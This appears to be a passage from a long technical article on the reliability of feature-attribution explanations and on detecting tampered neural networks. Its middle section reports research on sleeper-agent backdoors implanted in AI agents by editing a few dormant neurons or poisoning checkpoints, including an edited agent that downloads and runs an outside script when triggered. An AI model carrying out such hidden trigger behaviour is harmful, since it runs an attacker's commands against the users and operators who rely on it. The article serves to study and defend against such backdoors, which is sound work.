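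With these three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on random labels. The testers also rejected a model with a reset top layer and a model shown breeds it had never learned. But they said they rejected these models mostly because the predictions were wrong, not because the heatmaps looked strange. The model that relied on backgrounds made no such obvious errors, and its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. With integrated gradients, its average rating was slightly higher than the sound model's, at 3.05 against 2.81.

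Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the testers may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are easy to check by eye. Someone testing a classifier of tissue samples might not notice wrong answers as quickly. Still, in three of the four faulty conditions, a list of predictions was enough, and the heatmaps added little.

### Simple checks for honest mistakes

Software can run many checks of this kind automatically. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a set of them for PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks. One check trains the model briefly on a single small batch of data to see whether the model can fit it. In a test on 600 randomly generated network designs with 8,935 deliberately inserted faults, the tool flagged 81% of the faulty models as failures and gave at least a warning for 99%. Simply running the model to see whether it works caught 7%. None of the 600 healthy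 models failed, so the false failure rate for designs like these is below about 0.5%, at the 95% confidence level. In a separate timing test on existing models, the checks took a median of one second.

Checks on the model alone can't catch a mistake in the camera software. To catch one, a developer can save a few pictures with the outputs they gave during development, run the pictures through the whole deployed system, and compare the new outputs with the saved ones. Swapped colours, wrong scaling, shifted names and missing layers would tend to change the outputs. Once the comparison has revealed a fault, an explanation may help diagnose it by showing which inputs the faulty system responds to.

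### Whether an explanation changes when the weights do

Any explanation that is to reveal altered weights must meet a minimum requirement. Write E(x, θ) for the heatmap of input x in a model with weights θ. If someone changes the weights to θ′ and

E(x, θ′) = E(x, θ)

for every x, then nobody can detect the change from heatmaps. The gradient of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever either weight does. An edge detector lies at the other extreme, because it never uses the weights.

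Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this requirement into a test that researchers still use. It has two versions:

1. **Randomise the weights.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output down to the input or in one layer at a time. Compute the heatmap again and compare it with the original.
2. **Randomise the labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training data, train the same kind of network on them until it has memorised more than 95%, and compare its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

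The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. The combination's heatmaps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in its heatmap after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost immediately when the comparison kept their signs. The outline survives because the method multiplies an average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which leaves the image itself visible in the heatmap.

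An explanation method can produce scores that barely depend on the network's upper layers. Suppose two scores pass down through the network, and at each layer the new first score is two thirds of the old first score plus one third of the old second, while the new second score uses the reverse proportions. If the top layer starts with (1, 0), the scores after five layers are about (0.502, 0.498). If it starts with (0, 1), they are about (0.498, 0.502). Mixing in positive proportions evens out the scores, so the starting values have little effect on the result. The 2020 debugging study cites a proof that modified backpropagation methods of this kind behave similarly in deep networks.

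### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original verdicts depended on the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct method would then give similar heatmaps for both. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the label depends on only one part of the picture. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the sanity check.

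This shows that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the weights entirely. The result is less useful to an examiner, who can't choose the task of the model under investigation. If a sound network and a ruined one produce similar heatmaps on ordinary photographs, the heatmaps can't help the examiner tell them apart, whatever the reason for the similarity.

A more damaging objection concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

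(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps in the same small area, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.6 gives 0.60. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which gives 0.005. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that meaningless noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result, because it seems to react strongly to the new weights. In their own experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on a test that covers parts of the picture and measures the effect on the output.

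Binder and colleagues also explain why a good heatmap should sometimes stay similar when a network's weights change. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, changing the upper layers cannot make the network respond to it. Many modern networks have connections that carry information past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised a single layer in one such network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation had to remain similar too.

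The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the conclusion. After full randomisation in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of heatmap for medical scans still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), some heatmaps kept practically the same ranking of pixels after the last three layers were given random weights, while their structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals fell to around 0.5.

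Researchers now tend to treat passing the test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for a particular task. This limits the test's value for detecting tampering, because it destroys entire layers, whereas an attacker may change only a few weights and take care not to affect anything else. For example, the gradient passes the test, but on an input without the sticky note it is the same for the four-feature model as for a harmless one.

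### Weights as a program nobody can read

Software engineers have met a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* recounts how the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can hide a backdoor. Thompson's altered compiler inserted a secret way in when it compiled a login program, and it copied its own alteration into any compiler it compiled. An engineer could then read every line of source code, find nothing wrong, and still produce a login program with a backdoor.

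The essay applies this to neural networks, whose weights also carry out functions that the surrounding source code doesn't contain. Training roughly corresponds to the compiler. But neural networks are harder to inspect than the comparison suggests. Thompson's backdoor is visible in the machine's instructions, where a skilled engineer can find it, while nobody can yet read a large network's weights that way.

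In November 2026, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that they had turned capable AI agents into sleeper agents by editing fewer than ten neurons, without any training. They chose neurons that are almost never active and edited them so that, when a trigger appeared, each forced the model to produce one token of the attacker's command. In one model with 8 billion weights, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The command then appeared in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none of the tests without it. In a larger model, the success rates were 51% to 84%. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had discovered the core idea on its own.

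TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an edited agent worked normally on a server for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. An attribution for that step could well point to the error message, but attributions for the first three turns would show nothing unusual, because the edited neurons were close to zero and contributed almost nothing.

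Examining the neurons directly is more promising. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), advanced AI agents can identify such edits when asked to audit the weights. Zeng and colleagues report that defences built by agents flagged 91.4% of edited models without access to the originals, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. That is useful for checking a model already under suspicion, but on a public site where one model in 1,000 has been edited, fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be edited ones.

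Attackers can also exploit the training process. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A developer who continues training from a poisoned checkpoint may inherit its backdoor without using any poisoned data.

### Comparing the weights directly

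An examiner needs the earlier heatmap to notice that a heatmap has changed, and producing it usually requires the original model. But an examiner who has the original model can compare the weights directly, which is faster and finds every changed weight.

The usual tool for detecting altered weights is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, and changing one weight from 0.50 to 0.51 alters about half of those bits. The chance that a changed file has the same hash by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. An attacker who can replace the model on a website may also be able to replace the published hash, so developers can digitally sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

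A hash shows only that the file is the one the developer released. If the developer's training data contained a backdoor, the poisoned model gets a valid signature. Hashes also can't distinguish sabotage from an honest update, since both change the fingerprint. To tell them apart, an examiner can measure how far each neuron's weights have moved:

rⱼ = ‖w′ⱼ − wⱼ‖ / ‖wⱼ‖

where wⱼ is the list of weights of neuron j in the original and w′ⱼ is the list in the new version. Ordinary fine-tuning might move thousands of neurons by 1% or 2% each, while an edit might leave all but seven untouched and move those by more than 100%. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly and implanted neurons tend to involve large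 changes to a few. A backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning would also change weights broadly, however, so this pattern wouldn't give it away.

Interpretability becomes useful again once the comparison has found the changed neurons. With seven neurons to check instead of 12,000, an examiner can look up which token each one promotes and recover part of the hidden command. They can also search for inputs that activate those neurons, which is much narrower than searching the whole model.

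### Checking a model on someone else's computer

A customer who runs a model in the cloud can't hash its weights to check whether they have changed. The provider might have replaced the model with a compressed version to save money, or an attacker might have altered it. Cai's dissertation offers a test for customers who have kept a copy of the original. They construct inputs that make the original model as uncertain as possible, send them to the cloud as normal queries, and compare the answers with their own copy's.

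Inputs that the model is uncertain about work well for detecting tampering because small changes to the model affect their outputs most. Suppose a two-class model computes a score s and gives the first class a probability of p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). If tampering raises the score by 0.1, an input with s = 5 goes from 99.33% to 99.39% and keeps its label, while an input with s = 0 goes from 50% to 52.5%. The same change flips the label of an input with s = −0.05, so the customer would notice even if the service returned only labels. If each query independently had a 50% chance of catching a change, ten queries would all miss it about once in 1,000 times.

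Cai reports that the method detected changes accurately and with little overhead in tests on backdoored models, compressed models and models with some of their weights changed. Those results may not extend to edits of dormant neurons. In the four-feature model, no query without the sticky note could reveal the extra term, however uncertain the model was. Zeng and colleagues measured slight differences between the edited language models and the originals even without the trigger, but ordinary numerical differences between computers could mask them.

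### Code that runs when a model loads

Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold instructions as well as weights. Many developers have used pickle to share models, but a pickle file can run commands as soon as someone opens it. Those commands might steal passwords before the network receives any input. If they don't change the weights or inputs, no explanation can reveal them, as with the malware hidden in GGUF files. Scanning the file can find such code, and a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, can't hold it.

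The table matches each fault with what an explanation can show and with a more direct check.

| Fault | Can an explanation show it? | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped colour channels | Unlikely if the heatmap combines the channels | View the picture exactly as the network receives it |
| Mismatched normalisation | Not reliably | Compare the range and average of inputs with those in training |
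| Shifted class names | No, the heatmap can be correct | Run a few examples with known answers |
| Layer that never loaded | With some methods, if there is a sound model to compare | Read the loader's list of missing weights and test accuracy |
| Layer frozen by accident | No direct evidence | Compare the weights before and after a training step |
| A few edited neurons | Attribution may when the trigger is present; a weight audit sometimes can without it | Check the hash, then compare with the original weights |
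| Backdoor in the developer's own release | Sometimes, through trigger reconstruction or internal features | None that is reliable; a valid signature doesn't rule it out |
| Altered model in the cloud | Only if the service returns explanations and the customer has the original | Send queries chosen for high uncertainty |
| Malicious code in the model file | No | Scan the file or use a format that stores only numbers |

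## When do explanations mislead without any tampering?

An explanation can mislead an examiner even if nobody has tampered with the model or the software that explains it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what the model computes. Many unfaithful explanations result from a setting that the user barely notices, such as the value used to represent a missing feature.

### The choice of baseline

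The formula for integrated gradients contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, however much the model depends on it. In the four-feature model at (1, 1, 1, 1), moving the baseline from all zeros to (0, 0, 1, 1) changes the scores from 1, 2, 5 and 5 to 1, 2, 0 and 0, so the explanation no longer shows the trigger.

The scores still add up correctly to 3, the difference between the input's score of 13 and the new baseline's score of 10. Some researchers use this sum as a test of faithfulness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that every method with the completeness property passes it trivially.

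A black image, the usual baseline for photographs, causes a similar problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that with this baseline, integrated gradients ignores black pixels even when they make up the main object, such as a killer whale. Likewise, with a baseline of zeros for tabular data, the method assigns no importance to a blood sugar level of 0 when explaining a prediction of high risk, even though that level would be fatal.

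Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's own score is near zero. That check would reject the baseline (0, 0, 1, 1), which scores 10. It wouldn't help with a black cross on a white sticker. An all-black baseline contains no cross, so it may well score near zero, but the cross's pixels still match it.

A more general remedy is to average the scores over several baselines. In the example, averaging the scores from the two baselines gives 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, which puts the trigger back at the top. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) also weights the baselines separately for each input, so unsuitable ones count for less. A blurred copy of the picture is another common baseline, but it gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours, which would include those in the middle of a large plain sticker.

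The baseline doesn't always matter this much. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies integrated gradients inside a network's layers, and replacing the all-zero baseline with an average or random one hardly changed the rankings. An examiner can repeat the calculation with two or three baselines to see how much a particular result depends on the choice.

### Saturation

A network's output often stops rising once the input contains enough evidence. The gradient is then close to zero even for the features that produced the output. This happens when either half of the sticky note is enough to set off the backdoor. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the score for the correct class rose quickly as a photograph faded in from black, then stayed almost flat.

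Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it includes the steep early part of the path. However, software can evaluate the gradient at only a limited number of points. Suppose the model's score rises from 0 to 10 in the first 2% of the path and then stays flat. With 20 evenly spaced points, the first is 2.5% of the way along, so every gradient is zero and all the attribution scores are too. With 500 points, ten fall in the steep part and the attribution scores add up to 10. The examiner can catch this error by checking whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. If they don't, the examiner needs more points.

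### Inputs unlike the training data

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The output can then change because the input is unusual rather than because the alteration removed evidence. For example, a classifier may have a backdoor that is triggered by a grey square in any position. If occlusion covers parts of a clean photograph with grey squares of the right size, each square triggers the backdoor. The score for the correct class falls wherever the square is placed, so the heatmap marks the whole picture as important.

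*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of replacing pixels, including noise, single colours and local averages. The replacements that removed the most information also produced the least natural pictures. For most of them, the network confidently classified an image made only of replacement pixels. Filling the gap with plausible background didn't solve the problem either. The paper proposed using an artificial image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive, which improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping the picture natural.

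Developers can also prepare a model for such tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if the model has learned to handle the kind of altered input the attribution uses, for instance by seeing masked text during training. An examiner who receives a finished model can't change how it was trained, but can try several replacements and rely on the effects that appear with all of them.

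### Disagreement between methods

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) applied six explanation methods to four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The methods often picked different features, so the explanation depended heavily on which method was used. In one piece of code with a buffer overflow, integrated gradients highlighted a call to the function wmemset, while LIME highlighted a call to memmove and counted wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability.

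The researchers judged the methods by six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy:** removing the features that the explanation ranks highest should lower the model's score.
- **Sparsity:** the explanation should highlight few enough features for a person to check.
- **Completeness:** the method should give a usable explanation for every possible input. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)
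- **Stability:** repeated runs should give the same result.
- **Efficiency:** the explanation should arrive without holding up an analyst's work.
- **Robustness:** an attacker should not be able to separate the explanation from the prediction.

The formula for descriptive accuracy is

DAₖ(x) = f_c(x with its k most relevant features set to 0)

where f_c is the model's score for the class c that it originally predicted. A good explanation makes this fall quickly as k grows. The table gives the average results for the four networks, with descriptive accuracy summarised as the area under its curve. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score backwards through the layers while keeping its total constant. LEMNA, which its inventors designed for security software, approximates the model with a mixture of linear models.

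| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Usable for every input? | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 100% | Yes | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 100% | Yes | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 35% | No | 0.21 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 100% | Yes | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 29% | No | 180 |
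| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 28% | No | 4.8 |

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP were unstable because they rely on random changes to the input. On the network that reads Android bytecode, two runs on the same app shared at most 4% of their top features. These methods can also return an empty explanation for a harmless app. Deleting features from such an app rarely makes it look malicious, so the output hardly ever changes, and the methods need those changes to estimate which features matter. A usable explanation was sometimes possible when at least 5% of the random variations changed the predicted class, but for one of the Android detectors, only 31% of harmless apps reached that level.

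The plain gradient was stable and fast, but inaccurate on bytecode and source code. LEMNA took about an hour on the largest app. In one malicious app, it highlighted 2,048 features, while LRP highlighted 14. None of the six methods did well on robustness.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, which need the model's weights. For a model behind a company's interface, they suggest either using LIME or training a copy on the model's answers and explaining the copy. The copy's explanations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original model's for one of the Android detectors and about 55% for the PDF detector.

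Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) later found similar disagreement among nine explanation methods, which they tested on system logs, malware and adversarial images in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*. Methods that work backwards from the output, such as integrated gradients, were better at finding the relevant features than LIME and SHAP. But the plain gradient gave visibly different scores for clean and adversarial images, while integrated gradients didn't, so the better method depends on the task.

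Explanations can disagree even when the software that produces them is sound. If malicious apps nearly always request two permissions together, a network can rely on either one, and retraining it may reverse their order in the explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. When the two features had equal effects, their order flipped about half the time. An examiner should treat such features as a group and draw no conclusions from their order.

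### Tests that mislead

The measures that researchers use to compare explanations can rank a bad explanation above a correct one. In the version of the sticky note model where either half of the note is enough, the last term is 10·min(1, x₃ + x₄), and integrated gradients correctly ranks the two halves first. But deleting the top feature leaves the score at 13, because the other half is still there. A wrong explanation that ranks x₂ first does better for k = 1, because deleting x₂ lowers the score to 11. With k = 2 the correct explanation does better, because deleting both halves lowers the score to 3.

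The way a test deletes features also affects which explanation methods rank highest. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 methods by how fast the score fell as the pixels each method marked most important were replaced, and the ranking changed with the type of replacement. They prove that this happens even in a linear model. Replacing features with zero favours integrated gradients and occlusion, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient. Warnecke and colleagues mostly used zeros, which may have helped integrated gradients rank first.

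Deleting random tokens can even lower a model's score more than deleting the tokens an explanation ranks highest. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which deleting the 20% of tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered a vulnerability detector's score from 100% to 28%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it to 12%. On colour photographs, random deletion did better than most of the ten explanation methods tested. The likely reason is again that deletion produces unfamiliar inputs. A separate detector judged 64% of the pictures with deleted pixels to be unlike the training data, compared with 10% of the originals.

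To avoid this, He and colleagues test whether an explanation changes in step with the model:

1. **Growing backdoor.** Train the model further on poisoned data and save several versions. As the backdoor gets stronger, the trigger should make up more of the features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. **Growing trigger.** Add 10% of the trigger to an input, then 20%, and so on. The explanation should highlight more of the trigger as the probability of the attacker's class rises.
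3. **Settling model.** Save versions of the model during ordinary training. As the loss settles down, the top features should change less from one version to the next.

Each test computes the correlation between the two trends, where 1 is a perfect match. A method can pass one test and fail another. In the paper's examples, the plain gradient scored 0.98 on the first test and −0.88 on the second.

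Integrated gradients averaged 0.82 over the three tests on handwritten digits, 0.62 on small colour photographs and 0.45 on the vulnerability detector, where it was still the best method. It did poorly on the PDF detector, although it had ranked first there on Warnecke and colleagues' measure. A variant that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input was more consistent.

An examiner could plant a simple backdoor in a copy of a downloaded model and run the first two tests on that copy. But a high correlation doesn't mean the heatmap finds the whole trigger. If the share of the trigger that the heatmap highlights rises from 1% to 2% to 3% as the probability rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, the correlation is 1.

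Recent work hasn't settled on one best test or method. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when the highlighted features are removed, and *sufficiency* measures how much of the score those features preserve on their own. In the original four-feature model at (1, 1, 1, 1), suppose one explanation highlights only x₃ and another only x₂. Deleting x₃ lowers the score by 10 points and deleting x₂ lowers it by 2, so comprehensiveness ranks the x₃ explanation higher. But the model scores 0 with x₃ alone and 2 with x₂ alone, so sufficiency ranks the x₂ explanation higher.

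Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people must justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for. An examiner who wants to make a suspicious photograph harmless needs to know what to remove, so the test should measure comprehensiveness. To find out whether a sticker would also control how the model classifies other photographs, the examiner needs a test of something closer to sufficiency.

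Comparisons with known answers give similarly mixed results. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) finds that no attribution method is best across its controlled tests on tabular data. For language models, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 sparse autoencoder features with the effects of steering those features. SHAP and integrated gradients scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. Such scores might help to shortlist features for an experiment, but they don't show whether a feature promotes or suppresses a behaviour.

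The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a classifier trained on pictures with a marker in one corner. Its accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. On pictures without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple saliency map. However, the tester knew where to look, unlike in the test of unsuspected shortcuts.

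### What attribution scores cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A better baseline wouldn't remove this limit. As before, a method is complete if its scores add up. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the method scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model.

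A model with one feature shows the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three models that all go from 0 to 5 between them:

- The first is 5x, which is still rising at x = 1.
- The second is min(5, 10x), which reaches 5 halfway and is flat at x = 1.
- The third rises to 10 halfway, then falls back to 5 and is still falling at x = 1.

A complete method must give x a score of 5 in all three models. An examiner therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

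The theorem extends this to models with many features under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of values that the examiner is asking about. Second, the model could be any of a rich family of functions, including ones made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size with ReLUs meet this condition. If an examiner uses only the attribution scores to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input, then

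sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of clearing a model that doesn't, both in the worst case. The scores aren't guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each. A model may still use a hospital tag that has a score of zero, and a small change to a tag with a high score may not affect the output.

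Networks in practical use might be easier to interpret than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did so on images. The tests covered small changes to single features, which for images meant single pixels. The results are consistent with the experiments in which heatmaps located a planted patch, because a patch covers many pixels and removing it changes the output a great deal.

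The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, the common methods recover its behaviour exactly, and for a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive. An examiner can also change the feature and run the model again. Suppose that a change of one unit in the feature can never move the output by more than L, and that somewhere within a range of width δ the output moves by at least ε. The chance that n random trials in that range will detect this is

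1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, an examiner who runs five trials will detect the effect about 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Such testing is practical for a feature the examiner already suspects but not for a whole photograph, so attribution may still help the examiner decide what to test.

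### How people read heatmaps

An unfaithful explanation is hardest to spot when it looks sensible. In the buffer overflow example from Warnecke and colleagues, the software replaces every number with a placeholder before the network sees the code, so the network can't compare sizes. But some of the highlighted tokens stand for the numbers 50 and 100, so an analyst would naturally conclude that the network had detected 100 characters going into a space for 50. The highlighted semicolons and brackets look like noise but are better evidence of what the network learned. The researchers take them as a sign that it had overfitted to its training data.

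Asking people whether they find a heatmap convincing can't reveal such mistakes. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether each map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. A map could score highly on both questions and still be wrong. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, by contrast, found that security experts judged the explanations very hard to use, partly because they didn't fit what the experts knew about attacks.

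*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 online participants saw explanations, no explanations, or a map of the eye-catching parts of each picture that used no information from the network. The map is a useful control because if it helps people as much as an explanation does, the benefit can't come from the explanation's faithfulness to the network.

Studies can also measure errors directly by asking a question with a known answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps of photographs with several objects and chose the object they thought the model was focusing on. The study included a particularly accurate heatmap to check that people were paying attention, and 2% still chose the wrong object. The ratings by the 54 quality testers showed that judging a whole model is harder.

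Expectations affect these judgments. The participants in *IKIWISI* (2025) judged a model from a coloured grid of its answers, not from attributions, but people probably read attributions with the same habits. When a row was almost all one colour, some people ignored the one or two cells that differed. When participants checked an odd cell and found that the model was right, their confidence in it rose sharply. A chequered pattern quickly convinced them that the model was bad.

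Someone who expects a fault can make the opposite mistake. Even a normal model's heatmap can partly highlight a hospital tag, so an examiner looking for that highlight is likely to see it. Suppose a heatmap seems to highlight the tag in 95% of models that rely on it and in 50% of models that don't. An examiner who starts 10% sure of a fault should be only 17% sure after seeing the highlight, while one who starts 50% sure should be 66% sure. Both may feel that they saw the fault in the heatmap, but their conclusions differ because they started with different beliefs.

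Examiners can guard against this by mixing the suspect model's heatmaps with heatmaps from models known to be sound, and judging them all without knowing which model produced each one. If the suspect model's heatmaps still stand out, the examiners can cover the tag and see whether the output changes.

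## Can explanations be trusted when someone wants to deceive the examiner?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations computed after a decision, such as LIME and SHAP scores, can be useful in cooperative settings but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own classifier are in a cooperative setting, since they have no reason to fool themselves. The setting is adversarial when a bank explains why it refused a loan, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal.

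The bank can choose among explanation methods that disagree without falsifying anything. It also chooses their settings, the model and the data a method compares the applicant with. In one test by Bordt and colleagues, a linear model and a random forest (many decision trees combined) agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On a common credit dataset, they found more than 100 valid explanations per applicant of the form "you would have received the loan if...".

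Someone can hide discrimination just by choosing the comparison data. Suppose a bank's score is 2·income + 3·group, where group is 1 for men and 0 for women. For a linear model, SHAP calculates each variable's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average in the comparison data. If those data contain only women, the contribution of group to a woman's score is 3·(0 − 0) = 0. If half the people in the data are men, it is 3·(0 − 0.5) = −1.5. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that the bank penalises women.

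Bordt and colleagues add that an outside examiner can check the bank's explanations only by querying the model. An examiner who can do that might as well test the model for discrimination directly instead. With access to the source code and training data, the examiner would catch crude manipulation but still couldn't tell which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

This is a strong argument against relying on explanations that the other side supplies, but a weaker one against explanations that examiners compute themselves. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods. An examiner who fixes the method, settings and comparison data in advance takes most of the choices away from the bank, although it still chooses the model. Direct testing also requires some idea of what to test. An examiner can easily compare approval rates for men and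 women, but needs a guided search to find an unknown trigger.

### What the examiner controls

An explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, because they depend on different properties of the model. Compare the models f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.001·sin(1000x). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but the gradient of f is always 1, while the gradient of g is 1 + cos(1000x), which varies between 0 and 2. Changing the input of g from 0 to 0.003 changes the output by only about 0.003 but reduces the gradient from 2 to 0.01.

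Networks with thousands of inputs leave much more room for such differences. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, review more than 50 papers on these and related attacks, which alter the input, the model or both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work in which a model discriminated against people while LIME and SHAP showed no sign of it. The consequences depend on which parts of the system the examiner controls:

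- **Only the input.** The examiner sends queries to a company's service, which returns predictions and explanations. The company could be explaining a different model from the one that makes its decisions. The examiner can change the features that the explanation highlights and see whether the prediction responds, but otherwise has to take the company's word.
- **Only the model.** A hospital runs a trusted model and its own explanation software on pictures from outside. Somebody may have altered a picture so that the heatmap highlights the wrong region.
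- **The whole system.** The examiner chooses the inputs, holds the weights and runs the software. The remaining danger is that the developer trained the model to mislead. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes backdoored models that keep the trigger out of the heatmap. This can defeat defences that start from a heatmap, such as SentiNet.

### Whether robust explanations could become a defence

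In its January 2025 white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) questions whether anyone can use explanations securely and reliably to assess AI products or protect consumers. It does say that explanations help researchers discover knowledge and companies improve models. BSI wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees working out how to apply the EU's AI Act. A summary by the industry association Silicon Saxony, *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*, lists manipulation and disagreement between explanation methods among the problems.

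Noppel and Wressnegger are more hopeful. In 2024 they agreed that current methods weren't robust against manipulation, but argued that explanations an attacker cannot manipulate could become an effective defence against other attacks. The two positions are compatible, because the BSI is judging existing methods and Noppel and Wressnegger are describing what better ones might do.

Proving an explanation robust first requires a definition. If E(x) is the explanation of input x, one definition requires that

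‖E(x) − E(x̃)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x̃‖

for every other input x̃, so a small change in the input can cause only a proportionally small change in the explanation. A weaker definition requires the explanations to differ by at most ε whenever the inputs differ by at most δ. The first implies the second with ε = K·δ. In the model g above, K is 1,000, so an input change of 0.003 allows the gradient to change by up to 3. That is no protection, because the gradient only ranges from 0 to 2. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects to defining robustness by small input changes alone and proposes a measure that takes the similarity of the model's outputs into account.

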